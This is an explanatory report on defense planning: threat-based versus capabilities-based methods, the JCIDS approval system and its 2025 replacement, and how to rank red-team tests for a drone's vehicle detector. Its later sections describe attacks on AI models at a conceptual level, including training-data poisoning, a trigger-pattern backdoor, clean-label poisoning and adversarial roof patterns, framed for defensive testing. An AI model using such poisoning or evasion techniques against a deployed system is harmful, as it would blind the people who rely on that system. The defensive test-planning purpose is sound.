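The package costs $50 million and ranks first of six when Davis divides the score by the cost. A large package of sensors and communications scores higher, at 7.0, but costs $2 billion and ranks last. Davis uses the whole score in this ratio, even though the existing force already scores 5 without new spending. Dividing only the improvement by the cost would be more logical, though it gives the same order here.

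The ranking still depends on the weights, and nobody can prove that a set of weights is correct. Davis therefore suggests repeating the exercise from about three respectable points of view, which might include an officer worried about the next crisis and someone worried about a great war in twenty years. If an option ranks high from every point of view, planners can buy it without settling the disagreement. He admits that the harder choices require judgment.

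### Why Davis calls the contrast a red herring

Davis supported the reform but thought the department was wrong to describe it as a move away from "threat-based" planning, since capabilities-based planning is also very much concerned with threats. Nobody, he writes, seriously proposes to spend nearly $400 billion a year as insurance against the abstract possibility that some danger might arise somewhere. He calls the comparison with threat-based planning a red herring. In his view, the true contrast is between capabilities-based planning and dependence on a specific bounding threat, which planners represent in one or a very few point scenarios.

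Davis distinguishes naming an enemy from planning for a single scenario, two things the June official had treated as one when he called 1990s planning "scenario-based, threat-based". Planners can name an enemy and still examine thousands of ways a war with it might go, as Davis did with the invasion of Kuwait. They can also leave the enemy unnamed and fix everything else. Powell's generic wars would have removed Iraq and North Korea from the documents, but planners who then specified one warning time, one set of bases and one size of army would have had the same problem as before.

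Davis's career offers a case for his view. In 1979, he was the lead author of a Pentagon study of possible conflicts in the Persian Gulf, illustrated with a future Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, planners switched to the defense of Iran and gave that scenario too much attention for much of the next decade. But the study had led the Pentagon to buy fast transport ships and store equipment at sea, which would be useful in either war and in many others. When Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990, the United States had both. A skeptic could reply that the original scenario had been a good forecast, but the ships remained useful when planners changed their minds about the enemy.

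Davis also concedes that planners can't do without scenarios, because people think harder about a concrete war than an abstract one and need details to test whether a plan would work. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), written by a committee that advised the Navy, likewise describes scenarios as essential to earlier work on military transport, although that work's conclusions applied to many other wars. The committee also found that the Pentagon had yet to agree on what capabilities-based planning was.

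His criticism fits the practice of the 1990s better than it fits the review's stated reasoning. The department had a point that went beyond the number of scenarios. If nobody knows who the enemy will be in thirty years, a longer list of wars with today's enemies may leave out the one that matters. Davis's generic entries partly address this problem, but a planner still has to think of them.

### How close the review comes to "plan for what they could do"

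Some of the review's language is very close to that rule. The Department of Defense told planners to concentrate on capabilities that adversaries "might possess or could develop", whoever they turned out to be. A planner who followed this instruction wouldn't dismiss a type of attack just because no known enemy had shown an interest in it.

But the department was mainly uncertain about who the enemy would be, rather than what a given enemy would choose to do. Without naming an enemy, it still predicted that future adversaries would avoid American strengths and rely on surprise, terrorism and missiles, because these would suit a weaker side. The older military doctrine told commanders not to rule out an enemy's possible action because of such a judgment about likely behavior, whereas the department used one to decide which dangers deserved the most attention.

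The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review still called for better intelligence about what adversaries intended and planned. Two of its four main goals were to discourage rivals from competing militarily and to deter them from attacking, and both are attempts to change what an enemy decides.

Under the method that the department abandoned, planners deliberately made the Iraqi and North Korean armies in their scenarios bigger than they expected the real ones to be, so they were already planning for more than the likely threat. The 2001 debate was therefore only partly about whether to plan for what an adversary could do or for what it would probably do. It was largely about whether one or two detailed war scenarios could represent all the other wars the department might fight.

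A team testing the vehicle-finding drone can apply Davis's criticism whichever rule it uses to choose attacks. If it tries one printed roof sheet on one truck, at one height and at noon, it has tested a point scenario. It would learn more by varying the height, the light and the pattern, though each variation uses part of the test budget. The department's argument about unknown enemies applies less well here. It concerned dangers decades away, while the systems in DARPA's SABER program could be in the field within one to three years. The team may have a fairly good idea of who the enemy will be in that time.

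## What became of capabilities-based planning

The 2001 review called for planning around capabilities but didn't explain how to do it. In 2003, Pentagon officials built an approval system around the idea, and for 22 years many of the largest weapons programs had to pass through it. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered it shut down. Most of the system's critics complained about delay, paperwork and officers who approved almost everything. Others objected to capabilities-based planning itself because they thought it had removed the enemy from American strategy.

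### From an idea to an approval system

Officials called the system the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. Before it, a military service would often propose a new aircraft or tank and then explain why it needed one. Under JCIDS, officials were supposed to start with a mission and list the tasks it involved, including how well and in what conditions forces had to perform them. They would then compare this list with what existing and planned forces could do, and call any shortfall a capability gap. They would look for a remedy only after identifying a gap, and the remedy could be a new weapon, better training, different tactics or a reorganized unit.

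Suppose commanders need to find trucks hidden under trees at night, and to do it within an hour. Officials might discover that existing drones can see the trucks, but that analysts take three hours to review the video. Buying more drones would give the analysts more video to review without shortening the delay.

Officials recorded each stage in a document. The Initial Capabilities Document described the gap and the case for closing it. The Capability Development Document set the performance that a particular system had to reach, and the Capability Production Document fixed the details before manufacture. The most important documents went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which is led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and also includes the services' second-ranking officers. The council "validated" a document if it agreed that the armed forces needed what the document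 described.

This was close to the first half of Davis's method, in which planners begin with missions and results instead of equipment. But Davis had also insisted that planners choose within a budget, and JCIDS kept that step separate. The council approved requirements while the services wrote the budgets, so a program could be approved but not funded. Only the secretary of defense could settle their disputes over money.

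Officials also needed war scenarios to measure the gaps against. If each service picked its own, the Army could choose one that called for many tanks and the Navy one that called for many ships. So the secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, created the Analytic Agenda, a shared library of scenarios and supporting data. They hoped people in budget meetings would then argue about what an analysis meant instead of whose scenario to believe.

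The Pentagon clearly kept planning against threats after 2001, since it was still writing scenarios about them. It wanted more scenarios, and more varied ones, than the two wars it had planned for in the 1990s. That took much more analysis, because officials had to compare more options in more wars and vary the circumstances of each war. Many of their existing models simulated two armies wearing each other down and were little help in studying terrorism or propaganda.

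### A word with too many meanings

More than five years after announcing capabilities-based planning, the Pentagon still had no official definition of it, and officials disagreed about what a capability was. They used the word for an objective, such as taking a hill; for the tasks involved, such as firing on the defenders while other troops advance; and for the unit that does the work, such as an infantry company. The 2001 review had added to the confusion by using the word for the enemy's abilities as well as American ones.

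In 2004, officials tried to settle what "capability" meant by defining it, roughly, as the ability to achieve an effect, to a stated standard and in stated conditions, by combining means and methods to perform a set of tasks. This definition combined the old meanings without separating them. Two officers could still agree that there was a gap in stopping tanks when one meant that an invading army would get too far and the other meant that the Air Force had too few aircraft. More aircraft would close the second gap but might leave the first open, as in Davis's Kuwait example.

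The accounting was difficult too, because most equipment does several jobs. Suppose an armed surveillance drone costs \$100 million, and officials charge half of that to surveillance and half to strikes. An unarmed drone that costs \$60 million then looks like the more expensive way to do surveillance, because only \$50 million of the armed drone's cost is counted. But if nobody needs the strikes, buying the unarmed drone saves \$40 million.

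### Should planners name the enemy?

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan turned many people against the 2001 approach. Supporters of the ground forces complained that Donald Rumsfeld's planners had bought advanced weapons, such as the F-22 fighter, for distant wars while soldiers and marines went short in the wars they were fighting. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared the planners to someone who buys flood insurance while the house is on fire. Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, wanted to plan mainly for what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations".

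By 2009, the department was relying heavily on scenarios about particular countries for its next strategy review. The editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) describes this as more or less explicitly abandoning Rumsfeld's policy. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, and the Air Force was moving toward drones and propeller-driven aircraft suited to smaller wars. The editors wanted a mixture of the two models and worried that planners would now neglect distant dangers because current ones were easier to measure.

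Colonel Michael Pietrucha went further than Gates in *Capabilities-Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an essay for USNI News. He argued that planners who don't name an enemy can't consider its geography, allies, aims or preferred way of fighting. They can only compare its weapons with their own, so they end up buying whatever is most advanced. His main example is a short-range stealth fighter, which would have had plenty of well-protected airfields in Europe in 1990. In a war with China, Pietrucha thought, Okinawa would be the only workable base, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. A bomber with a longer range and a bigger payload would probably be more useful.

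This is a good objection to planners who ignore geography, but Davis didn't tell planners to ignore it. He advised them to vary the circumstances, which could include the distance to the nearest safe airfield. A planner who varied that distance would find that the fighter is little use when the airfield is too far away, without first having to decide that the enemy was China. However, a planner who has named China is less likely to forget to check the distance.

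Pietrucha's evidence about deterrence is weaker. He lists enemies that weren't deterred after 2001, from al-Qaeda to Russia in Ukraine, but he doesn't show that they would have behaved differently if the Pentagon had planned against them by name. He also accepts that nobody can tell who *was* deterred.

Both sides have claimed the 1991 Gulf War as evidence, but if anything it supports planning against a bounding threat, since forces built for one very demanding enemy also defeated a weaker one. Pietrucha credits the American victory partly to AirLand Battle, a doctrine that the Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet army in central Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits new weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, which came from programs begun in the late 1970s. The magazine treats this as a success for broad capabilities, because nobody mentioned Iraq at the 1989 confirmation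 hearing of Dick Cheney, the wartime defense secretary. But the Pentagon was planning mainly against the Soviet Union when it developed both the doctrine and the aircraft.

The most direct attempt to end the argument was *Bad Idea* (2017), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It calls the argument a "largely false debate". Like Davis, it holds that planners assess threats under both models and that the difference is in how many they examine. On this account, threat-based planning meant preparing for the two war scenarios of the 1990s, and nobody wanted to go back to that. Even those scenarios were poor forecasts. One began with Iraq attacking its neighbors, but instead the United States invaded Iraq.

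This answers people who think capabilities-based planners ignore threats, but it doesn't fully answer Pietrucha, one of the critics the essay cites. He wanted planners to study China, Russia, North Korea and Iran separately and write a strategy for each, which is much broader than preparing for two fixed wars. He and the CSIS writer could agree on how many threats to examine and still disagree about whether to tailor plans to particular enemies.

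The CSIS writer suggests it would be more useful to argue about how to divide money between visible gaps and needs that may appear later. Detailed scenarios are more valuable when planners have good reason to expect them. But even then, an enemy they have identified correctly can change its tactics, so planners should check how their forces would do if it did.

### Named enemies in later strategies

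In 2009, General James Mattis suggested that the military might have lost public support by moving away from threat-based planning. In 2018, as secretary of defense, he issued a National Defense Strategy, the document that sets the department's priorities. It put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and also named North Korea and Iran, the other two countries on Pietrucha's list. The 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge" and Russia an "acute threat".

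The 2026 strategy put defending the US homeland first and deterring China second. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* reports that the department's inspector general listed the department's seven main management challenges that October. Two of them were building enough capability and capacity to defend the homeland and to deter China.

A "pacing" enemy is the one planners measure their own forces against. China could therefore become a new bounding threat, though planners can avoid that by studying many different wars with it and not neglecting other enemies.

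Naming an enemy also doesn't guarantee that a service will buy the right equipment. In 2025, a senior service official who was worried about the end of JCIDS said that if the Army bought small drones for the Indo-Pacific, they wouldn't suit commanders there, who have to operate over vast distances.

### The order to abolish JCIDS

Hegseth and Feinberg first issued their order on August 20, 2025. The surviving version, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated November 7 and uses the Defense Department's new name. They told the oversight council to stop validating the individual services' requirements, except where the law demands it, and gave the Joint Staff 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS rules. This left the services to decide what most of their weapons had to do.

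In place of JCIDS, Hegseth and Feinberg set up a process built around a ranked list:

- The council identifies the joint force's "Key Operational Problems" and ranks them every year, working from the National Defense Strategy and other guidance.
- A new engineering office studies the highest-ranked problems, discusses them with industry and runs experiments on possible solutions.
- A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, picks topics from the top of the list and recommends what to fund, change or cancel.
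- Budget officials hold back some money each year, in a fund called the Joint Acceleration Reserve, to pay for the solutions.

Hegseth and Feinberg didn't mention capabilities-based planning or call for a return to threat-based planning. They still wanted the council to identify "capability gaps". Their stated aims were to find solutions faster, involve industry earlier, and bring together decisions about requirements and money.

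Former officials had similar complaints about JCIDS. Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel who had worked on defense planning, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*) that it had begun as "a promising concept", but that the officers on the council had come to support one another's requirements in return for support for their own. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, had calculated with a co-author that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in the system. In an op-ed, Greenwalt (2025) wrote that abolishing JCIDS could change the Pentagon as much as the 1986 Goldwater-Nichols Act, which reorganized how the services fight together.

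In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said that the council had never met a service requirement it didn't like. Eric Felt, who had worked on space acquisition for the Air Force, pointed out that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. Felt's point isn't strong evidence by itself, since a program may win an exemption because senior leaders already support it and have found money for it.

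Some people also saw a loss. The official who worried about the Army's drones thought the council had provided rigor and let the rest of the military see what each service was building. Gunzinger noticed that the order gives no role to the Pentagon's policy office, which writes the National Defense Strategy. The people who rank the problems are supposed to follow that strategy, but the policy office may be absent when the board decides what to fund.

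### What had changed by late 2026

The new process took several months to arrive. Bertuca (2026), in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, reported on January 30 that the department had formally put in place a detailed replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process. The department now appears to call the ranked items Joint Operational Problems.

According to government briefing slides on the website of MHSRS, a military medical research symposium, there will be no more 500-page requirements documents. The slides also introduce several new kinds of document, including one for a group of related programs and another for a specific need raised by a regional commander. The services keep their own formats, and the council asks only for certain data. Money from the reserve is meant to go to problems on the ranked list without waiting for the services' usual budget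 process.

The services have been slower. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) was still a temporary set of rules in July. In December, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the services were still finalizing their reforms. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the services planned to let more people contribute to decisions but were hesitant to give managers full power to make trade-offs between programs. They were also struggling to connect requirements, budgets and purchasing, which they had long handled separately.

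The commanders who would lead a war in a particular region don't control the new process either. In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, a paper from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, Tran (2026) argues that these commanders still depend on others to meet their needs, even for problems on the ranked list. The services often produce solutions that suit themselves and later consider how to combine them. Tran wants the department to put a commander in charge of each funded problem.

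It's too early to say whether the ranked list has led to better weapons. The GAO puts the average time to deliver a major new system at 12 years, and the new process is less than a year old. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the ranking, because Hegseth and Feinberg told officials to give industry only "a suitable version" of each problem.

### Whether the idea failed

Most of the problems were administrative. Officers can trade votes whether they plan against China or against an unnamed enemy with long-range missiles. They also had little reason to refuse each other, because approving a requirement didn't commit any money and objecting might lose them support for their own service's next request. Because the system left out the budget, it was also a poor test of Davis's idea.

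The 2025 order even brings back part of Davis's method. The Key Operational Problems look much like his operational challenges, except that they are ranked annually and given some funding. The main difference is that Davis drew his challenges from a long list of possible wars that he didn't rank, while the council works from a strategy in which some dangers already have priority.

Capabilities-based planning itself is partly to blame. The two-war standard of the 1990s was crude, but it let officials reject a weapon simply because it wouldn't help in either war. Once they had to prepare for a wide range of wars, almost any weapon would be useful in one of them. CSIS mentions a critic who wanted threat-based planning back because it offered "clear and identifiable benchmarks". Capabilities-based planners can have benchmarks too, but writing and defending them takes agreed terms and a great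 deal of analysis.

A test team for the vehicle-finding drone can make the same mistakes with a much shorter list. If the plan requires only that the detector be "robust to poisoning", one engineer may check where the training pictures came from while another paints yellow squares on trucks, and each may think the job is done. The plan should specify what the attacker can change, what counts as a failure, and under what conditions.

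The team also needs to fit the list to its test budget from the start. Suppose six specialists each propose ten attacks, each attack takes two days on the range, and the team has 40 days. Each proposal may be reasonable, but testing all 60 attacks would take 120 days. If the team approves them all and leaves the schedule for later, it will probably test whichever 20 are ready first.

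## Ranking attacks by what adversaries are likely to do

Many cybersecurity teams already rank attacks on computer networks by how likely someone is to use them and how much harm they would do. A team that tests the vehicle-finding drone under threat-based planning could borrow much of their procedure:

1. Name the actors who might attack the drone, such as an opposing army, a militia that the army supplies, and a dishonest employee at a contractor.
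2. Use intelligence reports to write a profile of each actor's aims, resources and past methods.
3. Match each profile to particular attacks. An army that has always hidden its trucks under nets might move on to printed roof sheets, while the employee could alter training pictures.
4. Estimate how likely each actor is to try each attack in a stated period, and how likely the attempt is to work.
5. Estimate the harm and multiply it by the likelihood, which gives a likelihood-consequence score.
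6. Rank the attacks by score and test them from the top until the test budget runs out.

The arithmetic is easy. It is much harder to turn scattered intelligence into ratings that two people would agree on.

### One attack on NIST's scales

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) contains rating scales that the team could use. NIST wrote the guide mainly for civilian government computer systems, with help from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It isn't binding on a military system like the drone, but the team can still adapt it.

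NIST rates an adversary on three characteristics. Capability covers its expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what it wants to do to the organization and how much it minds getting caught. Targeting covers how closely it has studied the specific organization or program. Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high, which one version of the scales numbers 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10.

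The team also rates the evidence for each attack, a rating NIST calls relevance. An attack is "confirmed" if the organization has seen it, "expected" if the organization's peers or partners have seen it, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, and "predicted" if a trusted source has only predicted it. The weakest rating, "possible", is for an attack that a somewhat credible source has described.

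Suppose the opposing army has some good engineers and many trucks to hide, and an ally has already found printed sheets on a few of them. The team might rate the roof sheet like this:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Moderate (5) | The army has moderate skill and money |
| Intent | High (8) | It wants to undermine the drone's surveillance mission |
| Targeting | Moderate (5) | It follows published information about the drone |
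| Relevance | Expected | An ally has seen the attack |
| Likelihood of an attempt | High (8) | The army is highly likely to try it in the drone's first year |
| Severity of the weakness | High (8) | Developers plan to train the detector against printed patterns but haven't started, and the thermal camera helps only a little |
| Likelihood of success | Moderate (5) | The sheet should hide some trucks |
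| Overall likelihood | Moderate | High for an attempt, moderate for success |
| Impact | Moderate (5) | The drone still finds vehicles but misses many |
| Risk | Moderate | Moderate likelihood, moderate impact |

The team looks up the ratings for an attempt and for success in a grid to find the overall likelihood, then looks up that likelihood and the impact in a second grid to find the risk. If several actors might use roof sheets, the team can rate each actor separately or use the highest likelihood among them.

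Some of the scales fit the drone badly. NIST describes an adversary with high intent as one that keeps a presence inside the organization's information systems, but a crew can attach a sheet to a truck without access to those systems. The team would have to rewrite the description, which NIST allows. It would also have to guess the rating for success before the test, because the test is meant to find out whether the sheet works.

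NIST lets organizations choose the formula for combining the ratings. A team that multiplied the scores for attempt, success and impact would get 8 × 5 × 5, or 200 out of a possible 1,000. The result is less precise than it looks. NIST describes its likelihoods as scores that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgment, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance.

Multiplying also distorts scores at the bottom of the scale, because "very low" is assigned a 0. An attack that the enemy is very unlikely to try would score zero even if it were almost certain to work and would be catastrophic, whereas NIST's grids rate it as a moderate risk. A team that wants a single number should at least replace the zero with a small positive value.

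### Records of real attacks

Threat-informed defense is security specialists' term for choosing what to defend and test based on what attackers are known to do. A technique that has worked only in a laboratory ranks below those attackers already use, and it moves up when attackers start using it.

The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It groups attackers' methods (techniques) under the goals they serve at each stage of an attack (tactics), such as getting into a network. MITRE adds to the catalog as it learns of new attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an October edition that added techniques involving AI and several recent campaigns, including attacks on US water utilities.

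ATLAS is MITRE's similar catalog for attacks on AI systems. Its case studies cover both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. In that edition, MITRE also began grading each technique by its "maturity", meaning the level of evidence behind its use:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
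- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Under these definitions, a roof pattern that had fooled a detector only in a university experiment would be feasible. It would become demonstrated if a red team used it to hide a truck from a realistic drone system, and realized if an army used it in the field.

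The catalog has continued to grow. The security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 edition. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, announced that ATLAS was moving to monthly releases. ATLAS had also added a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

These grades are useful evidence for estimating likelihood, but they aren't themselves estimates of it. A technique is graded as realized if even one attacker anywhere has used it once. Drone testers learn very little about what an opposing army will do from a criminal having tricked a bank's chatbot, so they still need a profile of that army.

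The catalog's contents also depend on who contributes. In 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for attacking AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Vectra AI counts 14 new techniques from this work. They matter to companies that use such agents, but a drone's vehicle detector is not an agent of this kind. A team that used the number of ATLAS entries to judge the danger to its drone would partly be measuring the software industry's interests.

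### The case for starting with the enemy

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI systems by attacking them should adopt the habits of cyber red teams. Those teams usually can't test everything, so they work out the goals, resources and methods of a particular attacker or type of attacker and imitate that attacker. This helps them find the weaknesses that real attackers are most likely to exploit.

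AI red teams, by contrast, often speculate about threats without drawing on intelligence. They may also attack only the model and ignore easier ways to do the same damage. Sinha and colleagues mention research on tricking chatbots into giving forbidden information. Critics have faulted this research for not checking whether a web search would turn up the same information. A drone team would make a similar mistake if it spent a month testing changes to individual pixels when the enemy could throw a tarpaulin over the truck or break into the database that receives the boxes.

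They also compare published work from the two fields, using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack or a scan of the wider system, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. This is good evidence that the two groups of researchers work separately, but weaker evidence about what red teams do in practice, since many of them, especially military ones, publish little.

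Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams state exactly which attacker they are imitating, build attacker profiles from threat intelligence and update them often. The teams would then choose targets by weighing the risk against the likelihood of exploitation. This is close to the six steps above, but Sinha and colleagues argue for the approach without running an experiment to compare how many serious weaknesses teams find with and without threat intelligence.

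Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, likewise want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity. They note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If that is also true of enemy armies, a team that takes its list from the research literature will spend too much time on difficult attacks and too little on crude ones. A profile of the enemy can correct this, because the team then has to explain why anyone would bother with the difficult attack.

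### Attacks that nobody has seen

If the only evidence for the yellow-square backdoor is a set of academic papers, a team using NIST's relevance scale would rate it "possible", or "predicted" if the team trusts the papers' warnings. NIST lets each organization decide how much evidence it needs, and tells it to leave the rest of an attack's row blank when the evidence falls short. A team that considers only attacks that it or its allies have seen would therefore drop the backdoor before estimating how much harm it could do.

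A more cautious team would keep the backdoor on the list, but would then have to decide what the lack of sightings means. NIST acknowledges that likelihoods are very uncertain for the most capable and persistent attackers, and describes approaches ranging from assuming the worst will certainly happen at some point to assuming an event is unlikely if nobody has observed it.

That choice alone can change the ranking, even if the team learns nothing new about the drone or the enemy. Suppose the team rates both the backdoor's chance of success and its impact as high. If it treats an attempt as very unlikely, the backdoor is a low risk on NIST's grids, below the moderate risk from roof sheets. If it treats an attempt as almost certain, the backdoor becomes a high risk and ranks above the roof sheets.

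How much a lack of sightings should lower the estimate depends on how easy the attack is to spot. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that the enemy has a program for carrying out the attack. Let $d$ be the chance that analysts would detect the program if it existed. If they find nothing, and they never report programs that don't exist, the chance that there is one becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

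Suppose $p$ is 30 percent. If analysts would detect nine programs out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If they would detect only one in ten, the chance is still about 28 percent. Roof sheets sit outdoors, where aircraft can photograph them, so a thorough search that finds none is good evidence against such a program. An enemy that slips altered pictures into a public collection may leave almost no trace, in which case a lack of sightings is only weak evidence. A team that gives every unseen attack the same low rating ignores this difference.

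Public records are also incomplete because armies often keep new methods secret until they need them, and an air force that finds a printed sheet on an enemy truck may not want to reveal that it noticed. Military testers can use classified reports as well as ATLAS. NIST mentions that some federal agencies give people with security clearances a classified list of threats. But these reports still leave out programs that no spy has found. A drone that hasn't entered service also has no history of attacks, so its testers have to rely on what has happened to other systems.

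### An enemy that chooses its method

In the 2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security and others set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists with methods that relied on a simple formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is roughly the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm. The formula is almost the same as the drone team's score, and it extends Singer's 1958 formula, which multiplied capability by intent. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that such scores can lead officials to spend money in the wrong places. Several of his objections apply to choosing tests as well as to protecting buildings.

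One problem is that the formula ignores links between its terms. Suppose an attack is more likely to be tried, and more likely to work, if the enemy has captured a drone, and the chance of that is 50 percent. With a captured drone, the enemy has an 80 percent chance of trying the attack, and each attempt has an 80 percent chance of working. Without one, both chances are 20 percent. Each chance averages 50 percent, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, before counting the harm. The correct figure is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34. A second attack has a 60 percent chance of being tried and a 50 percent chance of working, with or without a captured drone, which gives 0.30. If the two attacks would do equal harm, the formula wrongly ranks the second one higher.

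Risks also aren't simply additive. Suppose the two highest-scoring attacks are printed patterns that exploit the same weakness in the detector. A team that tests both may learn the same thing twice, when it could have used the second slot to look for a different weakness. The scores also leave out the resources each test requires. Testing one attack that scores 300 but takes 20 days on the range may be a worse use of resources than testing several that score 200 and take two days each.

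Cox's most fundamental objection is that an intelligent enemy responds to what the defender does. Paul Davis similarly argued that an invasion may be unlikely only because the defenses against it work. Suppose the opposing army can hide its trucks with roof sheets or set out decoys that the detector mistakes for trucks. The team thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the army will use sheets and a 10 percent chance that it will use decoys. Its developers can fix weaknesses that the tests uncover, but the team has to choose between concentrating on sheets and dividing its testing time between the two.

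| Test plan | Harm from sheets | Harm from decoys | Expected harm if the army keeps its habits | Harm if the army picks the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10 | 8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Sheets only | 2 | 8 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Testing against both sheets and decoys is better if the army can easily switch between them. The army's past habits suggest testing only sheets, but once sheets stop working, the army has good reason to switch to decoys, which would raise the harm from 2 to 8.

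Cox recommends handling this with what he calls two-level optimization. The defender first works out the attacker's best response to each possible plan, then chooses the plan that leaves the defender best off after that response. If $x$ is a test plan, $a^*(x)$ is the attack that would then benefit the enemy most, and $H$ is the harm to the defender, the team chooses $x$ to minimize $H(x, a^*(x))$. In the table, that means testing both attacks.

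The team still has to judge intentions, because it can't predict the enemy's best response without knowing what the enemy wants and what it would have to give up to carry out each attack. Israeli analysts in 1973 also reasoned about when war would make sense for Egypt, and they were wrong because they misunderstood what Sadat was willing to settle for. The prediction also depends on the enemy finding out that its old method no longer works. An army that keeps losing trucks under printed sheets would probably notice, but it might not if the drone only watches the trucks.

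### How defenders of scoring answer

People who favor scoring don't have to multiply threat, vulnerability and consequences together. In the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), a committee called risk as a function of the three a "philosophically suitable framework". Such a function can allow for a captured drone that makes an attack both more likely and more effective, or for an enemy that changes its method. The committee also cited Cox's paper and warned that the pitfalls of risk analysis are sometimes minor but might at other times invalidate the results. It wanted the department to hire people who could tell which pitfalls were serious.

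Defenders of the formula can also point out that invented examples don't show how often scores mislead in practice. A single counterexample disproves the claim that the formula always gives the right order, but it doesn't show whether the formula usually does better than the alternatives. Cox's approach also needs estimates that may be just as hard to get. Armies are often slow to change, and one that has printed thousands of roof sheets and trained its crews to use them may keep using them for months after they stop working well. If the team cares mostly about the drone's first year in service, past habits may be a reasonable guide to attacks that take a long time to prepare, though they are a worse guide to cheap changes such as a new pattern or a few decoys.

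Scoring can also account for attackers who adapt. They may respond to defenses by waiting, picking an easier target, putting more resources into the attack or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. NIST lets assessors consider this when they rate the likelihood of an attempt, and warns that the results of any assessment are valid only for a limited time. But the rating still depends on the assessor's judgment, and a busy team could easily fill in the table once and never update it.

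Threat-based planners can still consider unseen attacks. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models for discovering new techniques, especially in research, as long as the models are comprehensive and grounded in reality. A drone team could follow this advice by setting aside a few days for attacks that no enemy has used. It would need another way to choose those attacks, because a score that depends on past use can't distinguish well between attacks with no record of use.

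NIST warns that assessors who begin with known enemies may miss some risks. As a partial remedy, it suggests that they also do another assessment that begins with the harms they most want to avoid or with the system's weaknesses. A drone team that wanted to avoid reporting a bus as a tank would ask how anyone could cause that mistake. It might then find the backdoor even though no known enemy has tried one.

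## Ranking attacks by what adversaries could do

A team that uses capabilities-based planning starts by examining the drone rather than its enemies, so it can list most attacks without intelligence reports. It is harder to set the capability ceiling, which is the strongest attacker the team will plan for, but cryptographers, cyber defenders and the people who guard nuclear plants have all faced a similar problem.

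### From entry points to tests

The team first follows the detector from the first training picture to the last box on an analyst's screen, marks each point an outsider could reach, and asks what an attacker could achieve there. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three types: disrupting a service (availability), making the model give the answers the attacker wants (integrity), and extracting restricted information (privacy). Checking all three keeps the team from considering only attacks that hide trucks from the detector. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the enemy would try to slow the model down so that the boxes appear after the trucks have left.

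Next, the team writes down what each attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues consider whether the attacker has access to the data, the model or its code, and also whether the attacker controls the labels on the training pictures. Label control matters for the yellow-square backdoor, which relied on pictures of trucks with no boxes around them. If the drone's developers draw all the boxes themselves, an enemy who plants pictures in a public collection can't leave boxes out. The enemy would need a clean-label attack, in which the altered pictures carry correct labels. A team that listed the attack only as "poisoning" might test the wrong version.

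The team also records how much the attacker must know. Gray-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, cover a wide range between white-box and black-box attackers. One might know which type of model the developers used but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues don't classify attacks by cost, so the team has to estimate costs itself. The costs in this table are invented.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Cost |
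|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin over the truck | The scene | Nothing | A few minutes |
| Roof sheet designed on a similar model | The scene | The type of model | Two engineers, two months |
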